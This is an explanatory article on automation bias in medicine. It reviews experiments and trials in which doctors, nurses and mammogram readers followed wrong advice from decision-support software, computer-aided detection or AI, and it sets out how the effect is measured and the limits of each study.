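# Automation bias in clinical decision support and computer-aided diagnosis

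## What is automation bias in medicine, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat the computer's errors. In medicine, it can affect doctors, nurses and other clinicians who use software that interprets an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), marks a mammogram or warns about a prescription. Most studies find that clinicians do better with such software than without it. But the software is sometimes wrong, and a clinician may then accept a diagnosis they would have rejected alone, or overlook a danger because no warning appeared. Psychologists described the effect among pilots in the 1990s, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists medical diagnosis among the settings where there is evidence of automation bias with AI.

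### From the cockpit to the clinic

The usual definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In a study of airline pilots, they and their colleagues applied the term to errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. For example, in an earlier experiment by Mosier's group, an automated checklist directed pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them shut it down, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

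Automation bias leads to two types of error. A commission error means acting on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a case in which clinicians accepted a computer's false ECG diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) about a quarter of the time, and one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a doctor might prescribe two medicines that interact dangerously and not look the combination up because the prescribing software failed to raise its usual alert.

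A doctor who misses a drug interaction while using a decision aid might have missed it anyway, so measuring automation bias requires a comparison with people working unaided. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, made this comparison with 80 students performing a simulated flight task that included 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, while the other half had only the instruments. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Although the students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Over all 100 events, however, they gave more correct responses than the unaided students, averaging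 88.67 against 83.68. The aid caused some errors but improved performance overall, and a study that reported only one of these results would be misleading.

Automation complacency, a related concept, means monitoring a system too little, whether or not anything goes wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found it where people handle several tasks at once and the automated task competes with the manual ones for attention. Automation bias shows up in the decision itself, but inattention can produce an omission error, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two concepts as overlapping. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak and strong forms of the bias. In the weak form, users never consult accessible evidence that contradicts the system, which looks much like complacency. In the strong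 form, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. For example, if a computer wrongly reports an abnormal rhythm on an ECG, a doctor who signs the report without opening the tracing shows weak bias, while one who sees the normal rhythm on the tracing and still signs shows strong bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues count following a computer as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. If a doctor relies on a dependable dose calculator and nothing at hand could have revealed its one mistake, the outcome is bad but the reliance was reasonable. They define overtrust as trust beyond what the tool's capabilities warrant, and they also note the opposite failing, in which people reject advice better than their own judgement. A single decision therefore rarely reveals the bias. To identify it, one needs to know what the clinician would have done alone, and preferably how often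 the tool errs.

### The tools and the scores

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis or a drug. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a medical image. Researchers score users of these tools by sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease whom they correctly identify, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom they correctly clear. Suppose 1,000 women attend breast screening and 10 have cancer. If the reader (the professional who interprets the images) catches 8 of the cancers and wrongly recalls 99 of the 990 women without cancer for more tests, the reader's sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%.

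Omission errors lower sensitivity because the reader misses a cancer that the software didn't mark. Commission errors lower specificity when the reader trusts a false mark and recalls a healthy woman for more tests. Averaging results over all patients can hide both kinds of error, since the software may have helped in more cases than it hurt.

### The 2012 review

This is one reason the evidence was scattered when Goddard (2012) reviewed it for *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis at City University London. Goddard published the review the same year with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. The review included 74 studies from 13,821 search results, with about 30 from healthcare and nearly as many from aviation. Few were designed to study automation bias, and the effect usually appeared in a secondary analysis.

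The review's most consistent theme is that people rely on the computer more when they trust it and less when they trust themselves. Users who were inexperienced at the task generally relied more on wrong advice, though they also gained most from the tools overall. Heavy workload and time pressure probably also increase reliance on wrong advice, by leaving less attention for checking. Doctors were more likely to follow incorrect advice when the screen displayed it prominently. Giving information about a problem seemed safer than giving a command to act, and showing a confidence level with each piece of advice helped users rely on it appropriately. A system that is nearly always right can make its users less watchful. Many of these findings rest on one or two studies, and those on training and accountability conflict.

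Goddard pooled four healthcare studies to estimate the size of the effect. Each compared clinicians who received erroneous computer output with a control group. Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009) gave doctors ECGs with or without a wrong computer interpretation. Sowan (2006) asked nurses to find errors in orders for children's drug infusions.

| Study | Wrong decisions with erroneous output | Wrong decisions in control group | Risk ratio |
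|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, ECG | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai, ECG | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Southern, ECG | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| Sowan, infusion orders | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

The risk ratio is the proportion of wrong decisions with erroneous advice divided by the proportion without it. The pooled value of 1.26, with a 95% interval of 1.11 to 1.44, means that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. (Dividing the totals directly gives 1.28; the pooled figure weights each study by its precision.)

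Without the control group, these data would overstate the computer's effect. Clinicians agreed with the erroneous output, or missed the error in it, 54% of the time, but 42% of decisions in the control group were also wrong. The difference is 12 percentage points, so on these figures nearly four in five of the wrong decisions would have happened anyway. Computers and doctors both make mistakes on hard cases, so a doctor who agrees with a wrong computer may have made the same mistake independently.

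Goddard describes the analysis as small and indicative, with good reason. The three ECG studies carry 87% of the statistical weight, so the 1.26 mostly reflects ECG reading. Sowan's study is hard to compare with the others because its control group checked handwritten orders, which is not the same as working without advice. The direction of the effect is the same in all four studies, but these results don't justify applying a 26% increase to, say, a cancer-detection tool.

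### Right answers that turn wrong

Another approach is to have each clinician answer once before seeing the computer's advice and again afterwards. If a correct answer becomes wrong, researchers call this a negative consultation. Goddard regards this as the clearest measure of automation bias because it excludes clinicians whose first answer was wrong.

Four studies in the review reported such a rate. It was 6% of cases in Friedman's 1999 study of two diagnostic programs, 8% in Berner's 2003 study (21 of 272 cases), 7% in Westbrook's 2005 study and 11% in McKibbon's 2006 study. The tools differed, and McKibbon's doctors consulted electronic information resources they chose themselves rather than a program that recommends a diagnosis. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) has since found a rate of 7% among pathology experts using AI.

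Goddard did not pool the four rates because none of the studies had a control group for this outcome. Some people change a right answer to a wrong one just because they are asked to think again, and researchers cannot subtract those changes without a group that reconsiders unaided. A second look may also help people remember the right answer, and researchers may then attribute those corrections to the computer.

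Counting switches works when an answer is plainly right or wrong. For numerical judgements, such as the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it entirely. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the computer's 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move about 30% of the way, and cite a study of general practitioners judging cancer risk with AI in which the mean weight was about 0.54. The weight measures reliance, and it is evidence of bias only when the correct answer is also known, because moving halfway toward advice that is good and independent of one's own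 view is roughly what a rational person would do.

### Goddard's prescribing experiment

The studies of negative consultations also did not report how often the computer was wrong. Goddard therefore ran an experiment that set the error rate in advance. Twenty-six British general practitioners each worked through 20 written cases on a website, half of medium difficulty and half hard. Each case included the diagnosis. The doctor typed a prescription, saw the recommendation of a simulated decision support system, and could then change the prescription. The recommendation was correct in 14 cases and wrong in 6, a reliability of 70%. To limit second-look effects, the website did not let doctors reread the case after the advice appeared.

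That produced 520 decisions. In 235 the doctor was right both before and after the advice, and in 190 wrong both times. In 68 a wrong answer became right, and in 27 a right answer became wrong. Correct answers rose from 262 to 303, or from 50.4% to 58.3%. The net effect is the corrections gained minus the errors introduced:

68 − 27 = 41 decisions, or 7.9% of 520

So the tool helped on balance, but it also led doctors to abandon 27 correct prescriptions. The error rate depends on the denominator. Those 27 cases are 5.2% of all 520 decisions, slightly below the range in the review, but 17.3% of the 156 cases that came with wrong advice. Even the higher figure arguably understates the effect of wrong advice, because it includes cases where the doctor's initial answer was already wrong. About half the initial answers were correct, and the simulator assigned wrong advice at random, so roughly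 79 correct answers must have been followed by a wrong recommendation. Doctors abandoned about a third of them.

The 5.2% is the share of all decisions that were spoiled, while the 17.3% is the share spoiled when the advice was wrong. Since 30% of the advice was wrong, multiplying 17.3% by 30% gives 5.2%. If only 10% of the advice had been wrong and the doctors had behaved the same way, the share of all decisions spoiled would have fallen to 1.7%, even though the doctors would have been no better at catching mistakes. A negative consultation rate is therefore nearly impossible to interpret as a measure of how people respond to errors unless the reliability of the advice is also reported.

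The net effect depends just as much on how often the advice is right. If all 68 corrections followed correct advice, each correct recommendation had a 19% chance of fixing an answer and each wrong one had a 17% chance of spoiling it. At those rates, the tool would do more harm than good once the share of correct advice fell to slightly below half. This assumes that doctors would not grow warier of a worse tool, though they might well do so. It also counts every error equally, whereas a harmful prescription may matter more than several minor improvements.

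The doctors apparently could not tell good advice from bad very well. Of the 95 changes that turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, 28.4% made a right answer wrong, about what one would expect if the doctors had accepted advice regardless of its quality. Doctors who trusted the simulator more, and those with fewer years of practice, changed more answers. Both groups also made more right-to-wrong changes, but with only 27 of these in total, the differences were not statistically significant. Two of the four doctors who called the system unreliable still changed a correct prescription to a wrong one on its advice.

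The sample was small and probably unusual. A mailing company sent invitations to 3,005 general practitioners, of whom 119 opened the email and 23 clicked through to the study. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its prescriptions without advice, so it cannot show how many of the 68 corrections or the 27 errors the system caused.

### Correct support, wrong support and none

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, included the comparison that Goddard's design lacked. They recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree and gave each of them nine hospital scenarios with a list of medicines to prescribe. Each list included one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient. In three scenarios, the software alerted the student to the unsafe medicine. In another three, it missed the unsafe medicine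 and raised a false alert about a safe one. In the remaining three, it made no checks, and the students knew this. Students always had access to a standard drug reference and were told to check the alerts against it.

An omission error here meant failing to detect the unsafe medicine. A commission error meant withholding a safe medicine, which was the one named in the false alert when the decision support was wrong.

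| | No support | Correct support | Wrong support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission errors | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students working alone missed the unsafe medicine about half the time. A correct alert reduced that rate by 40.8 percentage points. When the software was running but failed to warn them, they missed the medicine 28.7 points more often than with no software. No alert pointed to the unsafe medicine in either situation, so the most likely explanation is that students checked less because they thought the computer was checking for them. The false alert about another medicine may also have contributed, because a student who had just removed that medicine could easily have felt that the problem was solved. False alerts also raised commission errors by 56.9 points, an even larger effect.

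Lyell and colleagues also varied how much information the scenarios contained and interrupted the students in some of them. Neither made a detectable difference to the bias, perhaps because the simpler scenarios were already hard enough. The students had little experience of prescribing, and no real patient was at risk. The support was wrong in half of the scenarios that included it, presumably far more often than in a working hospital, so the error rates alone cannot be used to estimate the net effect in practice. That would also require knowing how often a real system misses a dangerous prescription and how often it warns against a safe one.

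## Did computer-aided detection make mammogram readers miss cancers?

The students in Lyell's experiment prescribed for invented patients, but researchers in the 2000s studied how CAD software changed the way practising professionals read mammograms. In several experiments, readers with CAD caught fewer of the cancers the software failed to mark than readers without it. It is much less certain whether CAD led to missed cancers in ordinary screening.

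### The intended procedure

Much of this research concerns the R2 ImageChecker, a program that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998. It placed marks, called prompts, on a digitised copy of the mammogram. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Computer Aided Detection*. The reader examined the films and formed an opinion, then looked at the prompts to check for anything overlooked before making a final decision. The prompts drew attention to areas of the mammogram, and the reader judged whether those areas looked malignant.

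Under this procedure, a prompt could add a recall, but the absence of a prompt should never have removed one. The product label warned users not to dismiss a finding because the device had failed to mark it. In principle, therefore, CAD could not make a reader miss a cancer. One evaluation put its sensitivity at about 90%, but another found an average of two prompts per case. Because nearly all women who attend screening are healthy, this meant many false alarms.

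### A trial with no average effect

Taylor and colleagues tested the ImageChecker in a British trial published in 2004. Fifty readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) each read 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. Sixty of the women had cancer, and screening had caught 40 of these cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers, found between screening rounds, which a panel later classed as missed on the original films.

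The trial found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity. Readers missed 24.2% of the cancers with CAD and 24.7% without it, and they wrongly recalled 18.2% and 18.3% of the healthy women, respectively.

One explanation is that readers ignored the prompts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, checked this by comparing each reader's decisions about the same cancer with and without CAD. Of 2,988 such pairs, 220 went from a miss without CAD to a recall with it, and 202 went the other way. People often disagree with themselves on a second reading, so the 202 can't be taken as a count of errors caused by automation bias. But the direction of the changes depended on the prompts, with 43% for the worse when CAD had marked the cancer and 55% when it had not.

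Readers gained much less from CAD than they could have because they dismissed many correct prompts. If they had acted on every correct prompt and otherwise decided as before, they would have missed 14.3% of the cancers instead of 24.7%. CAD also tended to miss the same cancers as people did. Unaided readers missed 57% of the cancers that CAD failed to mark, compared with 14% of those it marked.

### The same films with and without CAD

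CAD missed only about a quarter of the cancers in Taylor's trial, too few for a close study of how readers respond to its failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty were cancers, and the ImageChecker had missed 20 of them, leaving 9 with no prompt and 11 with prompts only in the wrong place. Twenty readers from Taylor's trial read the set with CAD.

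The readers caught 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% with CAD in the earlier trial. The team had not planned a comparison group, and the new cancers might have been harder to see, so 19 other readers read the same films without CAD. They caught 68%.

| Output of CAD | Cancers | Sensitivity with CAD | Sensitivity without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Prompts only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
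| Correct prompt | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant, but the difference for correctly marked cancers was not. Specificity also did not differ significantly, at 90% with CAD and 86% without it.

Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers from the second group looked at all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was, and the team used their assessments to exclude six as probably undetectable. On the remaining 24, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it, still a significant difference. For cancers with no prompt, the figures became 33% and 54%. However, the exclusions left only five such cancers, so the most striking comparison in the study depends on very few films.

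The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they recruited the second group in response to the first group's results. They judged the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, although 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. Readers with CAD also did 9 points worse on cancers that CAD had marked correctly, which missing prompts cannot explain. That gap may be due to chance, or the CAD group may have been weaker to begin with. A weaker group would do worse by a wider margin on hard cancers, which CAD tended to miss. After the exclusions, readers without CAD had about 2.4 times higher odds of catching a cancer that CAD had not marked, and about 2.1 times higher odds of catching one it had marked correctly, so on that measure missing prompts made little extra difference.

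Studies in which the same people read with and without CAD avoid this problem. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi and colleagues describe two such studies that support the 2004 result. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, once with CAD and once without. The radiologists were less likely to act on a visible mass when CAD had not marked it than when they read the same film without CAD. Zheng and colleagues varied the accuracy of the prompts that seven radiologists saw, and found that less accurate prompts led them to miss more cancers in unmarked areas.

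Not every reader study found harm. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases that included 31 interval cancers. Their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1% with CAD, even though the software had marked only 16 of the 31 cancers. The share of healthy women they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%, so CAD seems to have made them more likely to recall women in general.

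The 2004 experiment was also unlike ordinary screening because half the women had cancer, and CAD missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with roughly 30% in Taylor's earlier trial. Both groups of readers saw the same films, so these proportions cannot explain the gap between them, but they may have made the gap larger than it would be in a clinic. The readers had learned what to expect from CAD in the earlier trial, and nobody told them it was now far less sensitive. Cancers made up a third of the cases without prompts in the new set, up from at most a quarter in any set of the earlier trial. Some readers seem not to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful because fewer were distracting. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of what happens when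 a familiar tool gets worse without warning.

### Why a missing prompt might matter

Alberdi and colleagues proposed two explanations for the extra misses. A reader who sees no prompts may stop searching early and never notice the cancer. Or the reader may notice something ambiguous, see that CAD has not marked it, and be reassured that it is harmless. This uses a detection aid to make a diagnosis, despite the warning on the label.

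There is more evidence for reassurance. For the 2005 paper, researchers watched readers at work and asked them to think aloud. Some readers treated a missing prompt as a reason not to recall. Taylor's data fit this. When healthy women's films had no prompts, readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of them without CAD and only 9.7% with it. Reassurance helped there, but it does harm when the unmarked film contains a cancer. The team found no evidence of shortened searches, although recall decisions were unlikely to reveal them. Eye-tracking, which the next section covers, is better suited to detecting them.

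Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, added a third possibility. A reader who knows that prompts are coming may wait to see whether CAD marks a borderline case before deciding to recall the woman. If no prompt appears, the reader does not recall her. This reader follows the official procedure, because they never reverse a decision to recall, but they still miss a cancer they would have acted on without CAD.

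This need not be carelessness, because the absence of prompts is informative when most films carry false ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and that CAD marks nine of the cancers but places no prompts on the tenth woman's film. Suppose it also places no prompts on the films of 297 of the 990 healthy women (30%). A woman whose film has no prompts has a 1 in 298 chance of cancer, compared with 1 in 100 for the whole group, so a reader with limited time has good reason to spend less of it on her film. The argument is weaker for subtle signs, though. CAD tends to miss the cancers that people also find hard to see, so a missing prompt is least informative on the films where a reader is most likely to want reassurance.

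### Gains and losses behind a null result

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, returned to Taylor's data to see which readers and which cancers CAD affected. They call a decision aided if the reader recalls the cancer with CAD but not without it, and hindered if the reader recalls it without CAD but not with it. As in Goddard's prescribing experiment, the net effect is the gains minus the losses:

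effect of CAD on sensitivity = P(aided) − P(hindered)

In the trial's raw counts, 7.4% of decisions about cancers changed for the better with CAD and 6.8% changed for the worse. The net improvement was only 0.6 percentage points, although about one decision in seven changed.

Povyakalo and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the effect varied with the difficulty of the cancer and the skill of the reader. They defined difficulty as the share of readers who missed the cancer without CAD. They measured skill as the reader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, also without CAD, so a reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and one who is always right scores 1.

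For the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers, CAD raised sensitivity by 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.003 to 0.028). For the 6 most discriminating readers on the 15 harder cancers, sensitivity fell by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257). The rise looks trivial beside the fall, but it applies to far more decisions:

44 × 45 × 0.016 ≈ 32 more cancers caught

6 × 15 × 0.145 ≈ 13 more cancers missed

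Together these give a net gain of about 19 in roughly 3,000 decisions, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this trial. With a different mix of readers and cancers, the same software could have shown a clear benefit or a clear harm.

The analysis was exploratory. The team chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay, so the intervals overstate how certain the results are. Taylor's own analysis had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. Regression to the mean may also explain the best readers' decline. These six readers were identified by their performance in the session without CAD, which probably involved some luck, so they would be expected to do less well in the other session even if CAD had no effect. They caught 40% of the harder cancers without CAD, compared with 29% for everyone else, and a fall of 14.5 points puts them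 at about 26%, close to the rest. Povyakalo and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely because skill and sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but the correlation only narrowly missed significance.

*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), a separate analysis of the trial, addresses this concern by measuring readers' skill over both sessions. It examined 82 signs of cancer in the 45 cases that at least one reader had missed. With CAD, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to call a sign suspicious if the software had marked it correctly, and 3.7 points less likely if it had not. The two effects nearly cancelled out. This pattern fits automation bias more closely, because the harm occurred where the correct prompt was missing. The best 10–20% of readers also did worse on some signs that CAD had marked correctly. Relying on the absence of a prompt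 cannot explain that, and the prompts may have distracted them.

### CAD in routine American practice

CAD spread through American clinics after Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Alberdi and colleagues report in their handbook chapter that a 2007 study of 43 centres and more than 200,000 women found that CAD hardly improved cancer detection, while specificity fell and biopsies increased. NEJM Clinician summarises a larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006. At centres that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity did not change.

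Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied later practice, from 2003 to 2009. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference well within the margin of error. Specificity was nearly identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

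Radiologists who use CAD may differ in skill from those who do not, so Lehman and colleagues also compared 107 radiologists with themselves. They had read some mammograms with CAD and some without it, in many cases because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD as without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97).

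This is the most worrying result from routine practice, but it is uncertain. The confidence interval nearly includes 1, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, those would include about 230 cancers, so the 6-point difference represents about 15 cancers. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill between radiologists, but sites with CAD may also have had different patients, equipment or workloads.

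A randomised trial could rule out such differences, but the one large trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using CAD with two readers. It therefore cannot show whether CAD made the single reader better or worse.

The American data are good evidence that CAD brought little or no overall benefit in ordinary use, but weak evidence for or against automation bias. Taylor's trial shows that average performance can stay the same even when CAD makes some decisions worse. Sensitivity can also fall for reasons other than reliance on the software. To attribute a particular missed cancer to automation bias, researchers would need to know that CAD had left it unmarked and that the radiologist would have recalled the woman without CAD. Lehman's comparison didn't use either piece of information.

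## Do clinicians still follow wrong advice from modern AI?

Image-reading software has improved greatly since the CAD of the 2000s. Modern systems use deep learning, which means they learn to recognise disease from many example images. In experiments, clinicians still follow wrong advice from these systems, sometimes to a large degree. But in the largest screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it, and in other studies doctors relied too little on AI that outperformed them.

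### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was real. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

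| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

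The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had advice for every mammogram, and the figure of about 80% is their accuracy when that advice was correct. The gap therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. In Lyell's prescribing experiment, the gap in missed medicines between wrong and correct support was more than twice the gap between wrong support and none. The harm in Dratsch's experiment is probably also smaller than the full gap, but without unaided readings we can't tell by how much.

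### Cancers that the AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison, using a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again with AI six weeks later. The AI marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. Forty of the mammograms were from women with cancer, and the AI had missed 14 of these cancers. The other 20 were from healthy women, and the AI had put false marks on 14 of them.

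On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. In their 2004 experiment, Alberdi and colleagues also found lower sensitivity with CAD, but they compared two different groups of readers. In this study the same people read with and without AI, so a weaker group cannot explain the difference.

Median specificity on the 14 healthy women whose mammograms carried false AI marks rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so readers recalled fewer of these women when they used AI. One possible reason is that low scores reassured readers about areas that had worried them. On one normal mammogram, reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read unaided, but only two did when the AI displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and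 10.

Both results amount to fewer recalls, which may not be due to the AI. All the readers did the unaided round first, and they may have become more reluctant to recall women by the second. That would have lowered their sensitivity on the missed cancers and raised their specificity on the healthy women, whatever the AI marked. A group that read the set twice without AI would show how much of the 32-point fall this could explain.

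The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes, which can help distinguish a shortened search from false reassurance. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. In the cases with false marks, fixations were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56 without it. (AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, which conflicts with the researchers' abstract.) Correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area.

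This is direct evidence that readers searched less, which the CAD studies could not provide, but the change is very small. In the median 25 seconds that readers spent on a case with no marks, they would make 11.8 fixations at the rate without AI and 11.0 at the rate with it. Losing less than one fixation seems unlikely to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half. The overall rate also does not show whether a reader looked at the cancer and dismissed it, so false reassurance may still account for much of the effect.

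*AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which AI had a more helpful influence. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, they spent more time on areas that contained real lesions, and their overall accuracy improved. But an AI that usually draws attention to the right places may also draw it away from the cancers it fails to mark.

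### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

A diagnosis that a language model suggests in fluent prose may be harder to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians received error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

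Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with the partly wrong set, a raw gap of 11.6 points. Statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Such adjustment usually accounts for chance differences between the groups or cases, which can easily shift the result by 2 or 3 points in a trial this small. The averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the inserted errors affected scores only on the other three, the gap on those cases was about twice as large, or 23 to 28 points.

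Like Dratsch's experiment, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, because every physician had access to ChatGPT. About 70% of them chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that without an untrained group, the trial shows that training did not prevent the effect but cannot show whether training reduced it. GPT-4o's age matters little here, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves to test how physicians respond to them.

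Some of this deference may be unrelated to computers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, believing it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

The physicians in the ChatGPT trial never learned whether their diagnoses were right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether feedback would lead physicians to abandon a faulty AI. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. A label, supposedly from an AI, described half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

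The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for everyone, and in the second it did not work at all. At the end, physicians rated its effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
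| Share treated, "high" / "low" patients | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Average rating, "high" / "low" patients | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |

Physicians in the first experiment withheld an effective drug from 44% of patients labeled "low". Their average rating of the drug for those patients was almost exactly right, but they overrated it for patients labeled "high". This may be because they treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients, which left only about three untreated patients to show how many would have recovered anyway. By following the AI, they lost much of the evidence that could have shown that the labels were wrong. They could still have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often under both labels.

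The high ratings in the second experiment cannot be attributed entirely to the AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and there was no comparison group that worked without labels. The labels do explain the 20-point difference between the two types of patient.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been behaving reasonably. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. In a hospital, a doctor who abandoned a tested classification after seeing a few dozen patients would often be wrong. But that argument explains the difference in how they treated the two groups better than it explains the difference in their final ratings, which they gave after 60 outcomes that did not support the labels.

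### Counting the answers that AI spoils

In the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 experts made 560 assessments with AI, and in 38 of these they abandoned a correct initial judgement for wrong AI advice. The study's 7% negative consultation rate is therefore a share of all assessments made with AI. As a share of only the judgements that were correct at first, it would be higher.

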